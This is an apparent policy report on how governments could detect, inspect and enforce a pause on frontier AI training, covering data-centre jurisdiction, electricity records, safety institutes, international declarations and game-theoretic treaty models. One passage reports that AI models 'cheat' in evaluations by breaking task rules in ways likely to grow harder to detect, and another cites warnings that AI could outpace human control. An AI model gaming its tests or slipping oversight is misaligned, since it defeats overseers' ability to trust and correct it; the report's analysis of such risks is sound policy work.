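A government has legal authority over property on its territory, whoever owns it. If an American company runs a data centre in Ireland, Irish and EU law apply there, and Irish police can enter with a warrant. American law also applies to the company, so the US government could order it to stop training in Ireland without asking the Irish government. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, also lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. If the two governments gave the company opposite orders, Ireland could enforce its own at the site, and the US could punish the company at home.

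Developers often rent their chips, so an order to stop should probably go to the company that operates the site, which is local and can cut the power. The operator may not know what its customer is doing, but a cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves between them. Thousands of chips working together for weeks suggest a training run, though not what kind of model is being trained. In 2024 the US proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those that train very large models. The EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan don't have a comparable requirement, and it would be one of the easiest measures to add.

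Governments sometimes give up part of their authority over sites on their own territory. Estonia keeps copies of its state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, and under a treaty Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would allow similar "data embassies", in which foreign law would apply to foreign customers' data. Japan and South Korea would also find it hard to inspect the American military bases they host. A country that wanted to uphold a pause would have to make sure that such agreements didn't cover large AI clusters.

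A forced shutdown could also be expensive, because many investment treaties let foreign owners claim compensation if a government effectively takes their property. The government would have a better defence if it treated domestic and foreign companies alike and acted under an international agreement.

### What other laws could add

Electricity records are probably the best way to find unknown sites. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, enough for about 400 H100s, to report their energy use every year. In 2024 South Korea began requiring a study of the effect on the grid before a new site can draw 10 MW or more. A government could compare such records with a list of declared AI clusters and visit the sites that didn't match. A developer could try to hide a cluster inside a factory or generate its own power, but this gets harder as the cluster grows.

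Cutting the power is harder to justify under present law. In the summer of 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, the Japanese government ordered large electricity users around Tokyo and in the north-east to reduce their peak consumption by 15%. It could do so because there was a shortage, which wouldn't be the case for a training run that used a normal supply of electricity.

Customs records of imported AI servers would help a government build its list, though they have the same gaps as sales records. Planning authorities could require access for inspectors as a condition of approving a new data centre. Existing centres already have planning permission, and in England an authority that revokes it usually has to pay compensation.

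National security law mostly covers changes of ownership. Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block the purchase of an AI company or attach conditions to it, and the other governments also screen foreign investment. These governments could use such powers to stop an outside state from buying a local laboratory, but not to stop a company from training a model in a building it already owns.

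The British bill could make cooperation harder in one respect. The government's October changes would allow information to be shared internationally only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. If Ofcom found signs of a hidden training run, it might need another legal basis to tell Japan or South Korea, or to tell China, which would presumably expect to be told as a party to the pause.

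### Can the AI security institutes find a hidden run?

The UK has the strongest government testers of the four. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and a budget of about $80 million a year, judging by an Associated Press (2026) report that its American counterpart gets about $10 million, roughly one-eighth as much. The UK government's latest Budget also set aside £500 million, but the institute may receive only a small part of it because the money covers AI-based cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing.

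In October the institute was evaluating the newest frontier models after working with developers and the US government, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). ITPro notes that the institute again had access to major American models before their release. The institute has also studied how models "cheat" in tests by doing things the task's rules forbid, and expects this cheating to become harder to detect as models improve. That could make the results of any inspection less reliable.

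All this access is voluntary, so the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that the institute has no guarantee of seeing a new model before release or hearing about incidents. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to the cyber security bill on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The committee would rather give legal powers to a separate regulator and keep the institute as its technical adviser. That seems sensible, because companies may share less with testers who can also punish them.

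The other bodies are smaller or have broader jobs. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on the safety of general-purpose models. It can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and, unlike the British institute, use the Commission's legal powers. Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in 2024 with a few dozen people, and the government has said it wants to expand the institute to about 200. South Korea opened its own that year within a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications.

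All of these belong to an international network of government testers that began in November 2024. Its other founding members were the US, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and Singapore. Members have run joint tests, including in different languages, to find out why teams get different results from the same model. This work would be good preparation for shared inspections. China was not among the founders, so the network would need major changes before it could act as a neutral inspector of a US-China pause.

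Testing a finished model also doesn't reveal a hidden training run. Inspectors can only test a model that someone gives them or puts on sale, and a developer breaking a pause would do neither. A suspiciously good model might show that its developer had broken the rules, but only after the training was over. Besides records and inspections, finding a run in progress depends on people who are willing to report it. The EU is ahead here, because since August 2026 its whistleblower law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. The British committee lists poor protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it identified.

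The British government calls AI verification an emerging field and has said it will be an important part of reducing serious risks. The institute's researchers could help develop it, but they would need to learn about chips and data centres as well as models. To enforce a pause from its first day, a government would need to train inspectors and pass the laws in the last column of the table beforehand.

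| Government | What it can see | What it can inspect | What it can stop | New law a pause would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Models above 10^25 FLOP that developers plan to sell in the EU | Documents and the model itself, including its source code | Sales of a model, but not its training | A cap on training and a right to enter data centres |
| South Korea | Systems above 10^26 FLOP that meet other conditions | Company records and offices, if it suspects a violation | Breaches of safety duties, with fines of up to 30 million won | A cap, advance notice of large runs and much higher fines |
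| Japan | What companies choose to tell it | What companies agree to show it | Nothing, except by persuasion | A cap, a duty to report runs, a right of inspection and penalties |
| UK | What companies choose to tell it; under the pending bill, large data centres and serious cyber incidents | Models that developers volunteer | Nothing, except through emergency regulations | A cap, a duty to report runs and a regulator that can inspect and halt them |

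## What do these governments say they want?

None of the third countries that matter most to a pause appears to have asked for one. Since September 2026, many of their leaders have called for independent testing of frontier models, common standards and reports of serious incidents. Twenty governments also want the UN to look into creating a new AI institution. These measures wouldn't stop a company from training a larger model every year, but they would help with a pause, because inspectors would need agreed standards and access to the companies.

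### The September call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the broadest of these appeals on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Its signatories want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems cross certain capability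 thresholds.

The part of the call about thresholds comes closest to a pause. For example, governments could set a threshold at an AI system that can do most of the work of building its successor. When a developer reached that point, the institution would call a meeting, where the governments could agree to halt there or take no action. The call leaves both the thresholds and the response open. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and creates neither an agency nor a compulsory testing regime. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that it does not suggest a slowdown.

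Mandatory testing before deployment would do little to limit training. A company could train a model far more capable than today's best and use it only internally, to develop the next one, without ever having to test it.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. They can't shut down a weapons programme, so the agency reports violations to the UN Security Council. An AI institution on the same model could verify a pause that governments had agreed to, but it couldn't impose one.

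Press counts of the signatories differ, mainly because of Finland and the EU. The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. President Stubb's office announced 22 leaders from 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

Several of the first signatories would matter in a pause. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's machines, a German company makes the machines' lenses and mirrors, and the United Arab Emirates hosts one of the largest planned AI campuses. Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore also signed. But the Netherlands made no commitment about what ASML may sell when it signed, and its government still opposes the MATCH Act.

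UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thought it too timid, arguing that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says the EU and the US could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that enforcement would be faster, but it would not let the EU limit the size of a training run.

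### Who was missing, and why

The US, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign at the launch. The US and China have more than 80% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI counted, and South Korea and Japan hold two of the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI processors, did not sign either. Because Taiwan isn't a UN member, an institution created by UN members would leave it out unless they made a special arrangement.

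The US probably stayed out because it opposes new bodies to oversee AI. Three weeks before the call, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to set them up, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. China's absence is more surprising, because Xi has urged the UN to take a leading role. Beijing may have objected to being asked to join a text others had written, or it may have been waiting for Xi's talks with Trump a few days later.

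Britain preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). The article also suggests that France may have wanted to lead an initiative rather than sign someone else's, which would fit what it did next. South Korea's and India's reasons are less clear, as is whether any of the seven has joined since.

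### France's two routes

France called a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI for 23 September. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the council that he wanted to strengthen safeguards without delay and organise global governance of AI, according to ChannelNews. Amodei, who also spoke, suggested that governments start with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states check each other's commitments, common tests for loss of control, and a system for reporting incidents that affect global security.

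The Security Council could be useful to anyone who wants a pause because its binding resolutions apply to every UN member. In 2004, for example, it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a pause, they could try to extend it to other countries through a similar resolution. But Britain, France and Russia also have vetoes, and any of them could block a resolution that froze its own AI industry. Barrot's stated aims were much more general than a binding pause.

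President Macron then held his own meeting in Paris on 9 November, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent took part in the discussions, but the US didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Leaders from Britain and Japan also attended, but their countries weren't among the six. The official text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites the September call as part of the groundwork, so France seems to regard the two as compatible.

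The Paris Call goes into more detail than the September one. Governments, companies and researchers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. These could help inspectors find a hidden training run. Developers promise to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and to set up ways to shut those systems down.

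Being able to shut down a model doesn't limit training the next one, so Mistral could keep its promises under the Paris Call while training a model that overtook the paused leaders. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

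### Britain's Manchester compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. He promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. In the same speech, he presented Britain as an honest broker in a divided world and announced an AI partnership with the US to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). Chinese officials may find it hard to reconcile that partnership with Britain's role as an honest broker.

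He gave more detail on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He wants the G20's leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in that city on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four principles:

- Humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to spot problems and intervene.
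- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for example in science and medicine.

Only the first principle could justify a pause. If a company could no longer show that people controlled its newest model, a government might conclude that the company had to stop training larger ones. Burnham did not draw that conclusion, and a company could also read the principle as a requirement for better monitoring.

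Burnham based his warning on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them if development stayed on its current course. It also thought that AI which improves itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute as saying that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and reports its view that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. This is a stronger case for slowing down than anything in the four principles. A government that fully accepted it might ask for a limit on capabilities until the techniques improved.

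The timetable is also slow for a danger Burnham describes as a tipping point. He acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the November 2027 summit, and wants international work to start immediately. IBTimes UK reports that the institute should publish proposals for international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Shared standards could be useful well before any compact. If British, American and Chinese testers measured a dangerous capability the same way, for instance, their governments could at least agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

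People inside the British government have doubts about the compact, and few know what form it will take, according to Politico reporting relayed by the Greek news site Enikos in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One senior figure described the approach as something close to a coalition of the willing, and another thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Politico compares it with the coalition of the willing for Ukraine, which has worked for almost two years on a post-war security plan that doesn't yet exist. Burnham is also caught between the Trump administration, which resists international regulation, and AI companies, whose warnings are becoming more severe. Some colleagues who know more about technology reportedly mocked him on WhatsApp for saying how quickly AI had become a major political issue.

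The G20 has one clear advantage over the September call, since all seven large absentees from the call are members. However, the Netherlands is represented only through the EU, and Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates aren't members. The G20 also works by consensus, so the US or China could block any sentence about limiting development.

The G20 summit in Miami starts on 14 December, so it had produced no results by 4 December. Negotiators plan a last round of talks on the final declaration for 11–12 December, and American trade proposals have already divided them (Осколкова, *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20*, 2026). In early September, G20 technology ministers agreed on a statement covering AI, research, intellectual property, workforce training and supply chains (*G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology*, 2026). Politico expects Burnham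 to avoid any big move in Miami and begin private talks instead.

### Canada's plan for technology stability

Canada signed the September call and the Paris Call, and it has proposed an international body for "technology stability". The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired that board from 2011 to 2018. The board draws up standards for banks and reviews how its members apply them, but it can't force them to comply. A similar body for AI could publish comparable information about each country's rules and warn about dangerous trends. It would need further powers to inspect data centres.

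Burnham also drew on this history in his UN speech, praising the small working groups that the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis to set principles for each country to put into law. The comparison probably makes the AI plans look easier than they are, because in 2008 the damage was obvious and no government expected to gain from another banking collapse. The worst damage from AI is still a prediction, and several governments expect large gains from moving faster than their neighbours.

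### Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states

Japan has taken part in the talks but has committed to little. After the Paris meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said she wanted countries to exchange more information on assessing AI risks, and offered the expertise of Japan's AI Safety Institute. She also stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, as Libnanews reports. That position is compatible with joint tests but not with a common cap on training. It also fits with the Hiroshima process, which Japan started during its G7 presidency in 2023 and which led to a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

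South Korea's government appears to have taken no public position on slowing frontier AI. But in May 2024 it co-hosted a summit in Seoul where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Besides the large American companies and China's Zhipu AI, the signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Many of the developers that might try to overtake the leaders during a pause have therefore accepted in writing that they might have to stop. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

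India appears to have said nothing official about a slowdown either. In February 2026 it hosted the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park, was called the "AI Safety Summit", and the change of name reflects a wider shift towards jobs, access and development. According to *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, a commentary in NDTV Profit, India will probably support the American agenda of growth and technology in Miami while pressing the interests of developing countries. The signatories of the September call promise such countries that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but this evidently wasn't enough to persuade India to join at the launch.

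The Gulf states are divided. The foreign ministers of the Emirates and Bahrain signed the September call, and Bahrain also signed the Paris Call. Saudi Arabia signed neither at its launch. The Emirati minister signed even though the Emirates depend on American chips and Washington opposes new oversight bodies. But the Emirates agreed only to explore an institution, and their plans for a 5 GW campus didn't change.

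### Statements and spending

Almost all of these governments are paying to expand AI at home. The table lists the texts each government had signed at launch, alongside a prominent spending commitment. The amounts can't be ranked, because they cover different periods and some include private money or chip factories.

| Government | September call | Paris Call | Spending on national AI |
|---|---|---|---|
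| EU | Yes, through the Commission president | No | €20 billion for AI gigafactories |
| UK | No | Took part, did not sign | £2 billion for its AI plan (2025 spending review) |
| France | No | Yes | €109 billion in investment pledges, mostly private (2025) |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | C$2 billion over five years for computing (2024 budget) |
| Japan | No | Took part, did not sign | At least ¥10 trillion for AI and chips by fiscal 2030 |
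| South Korea | No | No | 10.1 trillion won proposed for 2026 |
| India | No | No | 103.7 billion rupees over five years (2024) |
| UAE | Yes | No | Mostly through state-backed companies such as G42 |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | Mostly through Humain, which the state owns |

The share of the money that goes to safety is more revealing than the totals. Canada's 2024 budget gave C$50 million to a new AI safety institute, one-fortieth of the amount for computing. India's programme set aside about 205 million rupees for "safe and trusted AI", or 0.2% of the total. Britain's share is larger. Its £2 billion, spread over four years, comes to £500 million a year, roughly eight times the budget of the AI Security Institute. By this measure Britain takes safety more seriously than Canada does, although Canada signed both declarations and Britain signed neither.

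Whether a country signed the declarations is also a poor guide to its domestic law. Burnham wants developers everywhere to report incidents and accept independent scrutiny, but Britain doesn't yet require this of companies on its own territory. South Korea signed neither declaration, but it already has a law that lets officials enter a company's offices.

Some governments have also joined American initiatives with a different emphasis. Norway, which co-led the September call, has joined Pax Silica, a US-led programme to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical raw materials. Its trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, expects membership to bring economic and security benefits, according to the Norwegian Government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Nearly three dozen countries have signed a declaration on AI regulatory policy under Pax Silica, MLex reports in *US publishes list of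 nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*. Norway could take part in both efforts without contradiction, but it might have to choose between them if the UN institution recommended limits that the US government rejected.

A country can sincerely call for oversight while spending on AI. It may want safer models and also want computers for its universities and hospitals, and most such projects could continue under a cap on the largest training runs. But even a modest programme can buy enough chips to catch up with the paused leaders. At the price per chip of xAI's Colossus, about $35,000, Canada's C$2 billion would buy roughly 40,000 chips. That is four times the number needed to match the leaders in about one to four years. Canada plans to spread the money over many users and projects rather than build such a cluster, but a later government could decide to build one.

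## Why might a capable country stay out of a pause?

A capable country would probably stay out of a pause if its government expected to gain more by continuing than it would lose through added danger, penalties and missed benefits. The government's view of the danger may matter most, because estimates of the danger vary far more than the penalties other countries could realistically impose.

### The choice facing one government

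A government that looks only at its own country's interests stays out if

G > rL + P + B.

G is what the country expects to gain by continuing, including income from AI products, military security and the prestige of having a leading laboratory, and r is the probability that its own programme causes a catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise have happened. L is the harm that catastrophe would do to the country itself. P is the harm it would suffer from penalties for staying out, and B is the value of the benefits only members receive.

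Suppose a government values continuing at $100 billion and puts the loss from a catastrophe, L, at $10 trillion, about five years of output for an economy the size of Canada's. Penalties for staying out would cost it $30 billion, and membership would be worth $20 billion. It joins if it thinks joining would lower the probability of catastrophe, r, by at least 0.5 percentage points, since the expected loss avoided, rL, is then at least $50 billion. If r is 5 points, rL is $500 billion, and it would join even without penalties or benefits. If r is 0.1 points, rL is only $10 billion, and penalties would have to rise to $70 billion for it to join.

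These amounts also change during a pause. A programme far behind the paused leaders can't yet build anything more dangerous than the leaders already have, so r is close to zero at first, while the gains from catching up begin early. Even a government that fears superintelligence might therefore continue until it had nearly matched the leaders, and join then. A pause could remove this reason for waiting by setting its cap at the leaders' level, so that members could catch up after joining. But more countries would then be close to being able to build something more dangerous. The much lower cap in MIRI's draft agreement avoids that problem but would keep late starters behind.

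Whether a country stays out of a pause also depends on what its neighbours do. Saudi Arabia might hesitate to pause AI development while the United Arab Emirates continued, even if it had no hope of overtaking the US.

### When one careless developer is enough

A public good benefits everyone, including those who don't contribute to it. The temptation to free-ride, or leave the work to others, depends on how individual efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) contrasts the usual case, in which efforts add up, with one in which only the smallest effort counts.

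Cutting carbon emissions is a typical case. If one of five equal emitters refuses, the other four still achieve four-fifths of the planned reduction. A dyke around an island is different because water comes in at the lowest stretch, and extra height elsewhere doesn't help. A pause is like the dyke because one developer could cause the disaster even if all the others were careful.

Suppose each outside programme has a 5% chance of crossing the line at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, and that the chances are independent. With n programmes, the chance that at least one crosses it is

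1 − 0.95^n.

One programme gives a 5% risk, and five together give about 23%. The total would also be about 23% if one of the five had a 20% risk and the other four had 1% each. Stopping the four careful programmes would lower the total only to 20%, while stopping the careless one would lower it to about 4%.

The comparison with a dyke is imperfect because partial restraint is still valuable. If five programmes each carry a 5% risk and four of them stop, the total risk falls from 23% to 5%. The comparison fits better over a long pause. If the 5% risk is annual, a single programme outside the pause carries a 64% risk over 20 years. The risks may also be linked. Five programmes that use the same methods might all turn out safe or all turn out dangerous, and their combined risk would then be closer to 5%.

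In theory, people should free-ride least when the smallest effort decides the result, because any one person can ruin the result. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this in experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and found the most free-riding when only the best effort counts. AI safety research is partly like the second case, since every country could use the best method anyone found. A country might therefore join a pause and leave the safety research to others.

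These results are only mildly encouraging for a pause. Participants in such experiments know what each outcome will pay them, whereas governments disagree about whether AI development is dangerous. The countries that doubt the danger are the most likely to stay out, and they would probably also take the fewest precautions.

### Why large treaties unravel

The economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that must be self-enforcing because no world government can make countries join or comply. In the simplest version of his model (Barrett 1998, *A Theory of International Cooperation*), a country that restrains itself gives up c and provides every country, itself included, a benefit of b. If z countries cooperate, each of them gets bz − c and each outsider gets bz.

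Suppose ten countries agree to a pause. Each country that pauses gives up 10 units of benefit, but its pause is worth 4 units to every country, including itself. If all ten pause, each gets 30. A country that leaves gets 36, because the other nine carry on. They could threaten to dissolve the treaty if anyone left, but the threat isn't credible because each of them still gains 26 by continuing. The same reasoning applies to each further departure until only three members remain, who get 2 each. If one of those three left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the deserter would get nothing.

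If b is 1.1 instead, a treaty is worthwhile only if all ten countries join. All ten will stay in it, but each gains only 1. Barrett finds more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can include nearly every country only when cooperation achieves little. Differences between countries don't seem to help. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modelled two types of country that differ in how much pollution harms them, and found that the stable coalitions were still very small.

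Barrett also distinguishes breaking a treaty from declining to sign it. Under international law, countries are expected to keep the promises they make, but they don't have to make any. In his model, a treaty that can deter countries from leaving can also deter them from cheating. Research on enforcing a pause concentrates on detecting violations, but a country outside the treaty has no violation to hide because it never promised to stop.

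A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. If the treaty in the first example needed all ten, a country that refused would get nothing instead of 36, so it should sign. The threat again lacks credibility, because the nine willing countries would be better off lowering the threshold than giving up, and the tenth knows it. The clause should work better for a pause than for emissions if one country's programme outside the pause could undo most of the benefit, because the others would then have a real reason not to start without that country.

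A penalty for staying out works more directly. In the example, an outsider does better than a member by 6, so a penalty of 7 keeps all ten countries in. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals penalizes outsiders by restricting trade with them, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such measure.

### Climate clubs

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) contains the best-known calculation of how large a trade penalty has to be to get countries to join a climate agreement. Members of the proposed club would set a minimum domestic price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%.

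No region joined the club without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff achieved all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. For most tariffs, the $100 target cut emissions no more than the $50 target, and sometimes less. So many regions refused to join at $100 that the club was small, and being shut out of it cost them little.

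In one example, the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries are already in the club. Without a tariff, the US would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion the US would gain by charging tariffs to the countries still outside, and the other $15.6 billion comes from the tariffs it would avoid.

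Nordhaus's result on climate clubs may not carry over to AI. Countries that impose his tariff on outsiders gain from it, at least while the tariff is low, although the Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* points out that tariffs also raise prices for members' own consumers. A country that refuses to sell chips or chipmaking machines, by contrast, loses money. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, but South Korea could do so by withholding memory chips.

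The gains from staying out may also be much larger. A tariff of a few per cent can outweigh $8.2 billion a year, but it would do little to sway a government that expected to overtake both superpowers. For a government that doubts the danger, a pause is like the $100 carbon price, a demand it would accept large losses to avoid. Most other governments have no frontier programme, so they would give up much less by joining.

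Offering countries rewards for joining a pause could lead to repeated haggling over how to divide them. Nordhaus imagines three regions that split a surplus of 300 equally, so each gets 100. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new division can be undone in the same way. Offering every member the same terms would avoid this, but might not persuade the countries with the most to lose.

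### Do beliefs matter more than penalties?

In the example at the start, raising a government's estimate of r from 0.1% to 1% has the same effect as $90 billion of extra penalties. Informed people's estimates of the danger from advanced AI differ by much more than a factor of ten, but a coalition could not easily make its penalties ten times as severe. A government that doubts the danger sees a pause mainly as lost profit, while one that expects its own programme to end in disaster has little reason to free-ride, because it would be among the victims.

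A small country could lose more from its own dangerous AI programme than from its own carbon emissions. Nordhaus calculates that a country acting alone would set a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions multiplied by its share of world output. A country with 1% of world output would therefore count only 1% of the harm it caused, and could ignore the rest at little risk to itself. A small country with a dangerous AI programme would also count only its own losses, but those could be everything it has.

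Two recent models support the idea that states' beliefs affect whether they pause. In one, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between racing, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, and pausing. If they think losing control would do little harm compared with the value of the prize, both race. If they think the harm would be great enough, both pause out of self-interest. In between, in some cases both would stop if they trusted each other, and in others the leader stops and the weaker state races to overtake it. A third country during a US-China pause would be in the weaker state's position.

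Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about two profit-seeking companies. Disaster becomes possible when the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the companies only race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and they can hold back without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because one could build a lead before the other responded.

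Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, unlike the two sides in both models, and a single sceptical government could continue developing AI while all the others stopped. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, but they rely heavily on open letters and opinion polls, many of them American, which are weak evidence of what ministers in Seoul or Abu Dhabi believe. Two of the paper's authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

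A frightened government might still stay out of a pause. It could believe that its own laboratory is unusually careful, so that r is small for its programme and large for everyone else's. It could also expect the pause to fail and want to be ahead when it does. Governments that want the money may also find it easy to believe the experts who say there is no danger. Penalties would therefore be useful, especially for influencing governments that are close to undecided.

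### Models with more than two players

No published model appears to cover three or more states deciding whether to join an AI pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players, which leaves out the differences in size and belief that make third countries hard to predict. The models with more players are about companies or research teams.

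In an early model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2016), restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), any number of competitors choose how careful to be, and cutting corners improves their chance of winning. They also differ in "enmity", meaning how bad a rival's victory would be for them compared with a disaster. A country that dreads American or Chinese dominance almost as much as catastrophe would take large risks to prevent that dominance. A pause should weaken this motive while the pause lasts, because neither leader is about to win.

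In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and those that skip safety precautions risk being found out. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race in which an unsafe step takes a company 50% farther than a safe one. Unsafe steps increase the risk of a setback only for the winner, so the game is a poor guide to a danger that everyone shares.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI development with a shared risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and considers only its own share of the harm it might cause. Adding laboratories makes each one more willing to accept danger to move faster. With three laboratories and no common rule, the most dangerous stage of development lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. With a common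 rule, it lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If only one laboratory follows the rule, the others slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

These percentages depend on illustrative assumptions, so the comparison is more useful than the levels. The laboratories in the model race even though they all agree on the danger, which suggests a limit to the argument about beliefs. Gan attributes 65% of the extra risk to competition for the prize and the rest to ignoring harm to others. Competition accounts for 44% if the danger starts at 25% instead of 75%. Making it less profitable to overtake the leaders might therefore help even with governments that already take the danger seriously.

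*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models only two countries but shows how much a country outside a pause can matter. In its example, the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research while the other country, six months behind, keeps racing. The chance of catastrophe is 29% if the danger ends once the leader resumes and finishes first. If the follower also continues to the end, the chance is 94%, only slightly below the 99% without a pause. The follower's safety research is less effective than the leader's, so the follower is the more likely source of a catastrophe.

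### Which members would a pause need first?

Which countries join matters more than how many. Fifty countries without large data centres could satisfy a clause requiring 50 signatures without reducing the danger. A threshold based on computing power has the opposite problem, because the US and China could reach 80% by themselves.

A better clause would name the countries that could overtake the paused leaders before the pause is due to end, and those that control the supply of chips. The chip suppliers would be especially valuable members because they can slow down countries that refuse to join. But a named country could demand major concessions in exchange for signing, so the list should be short.

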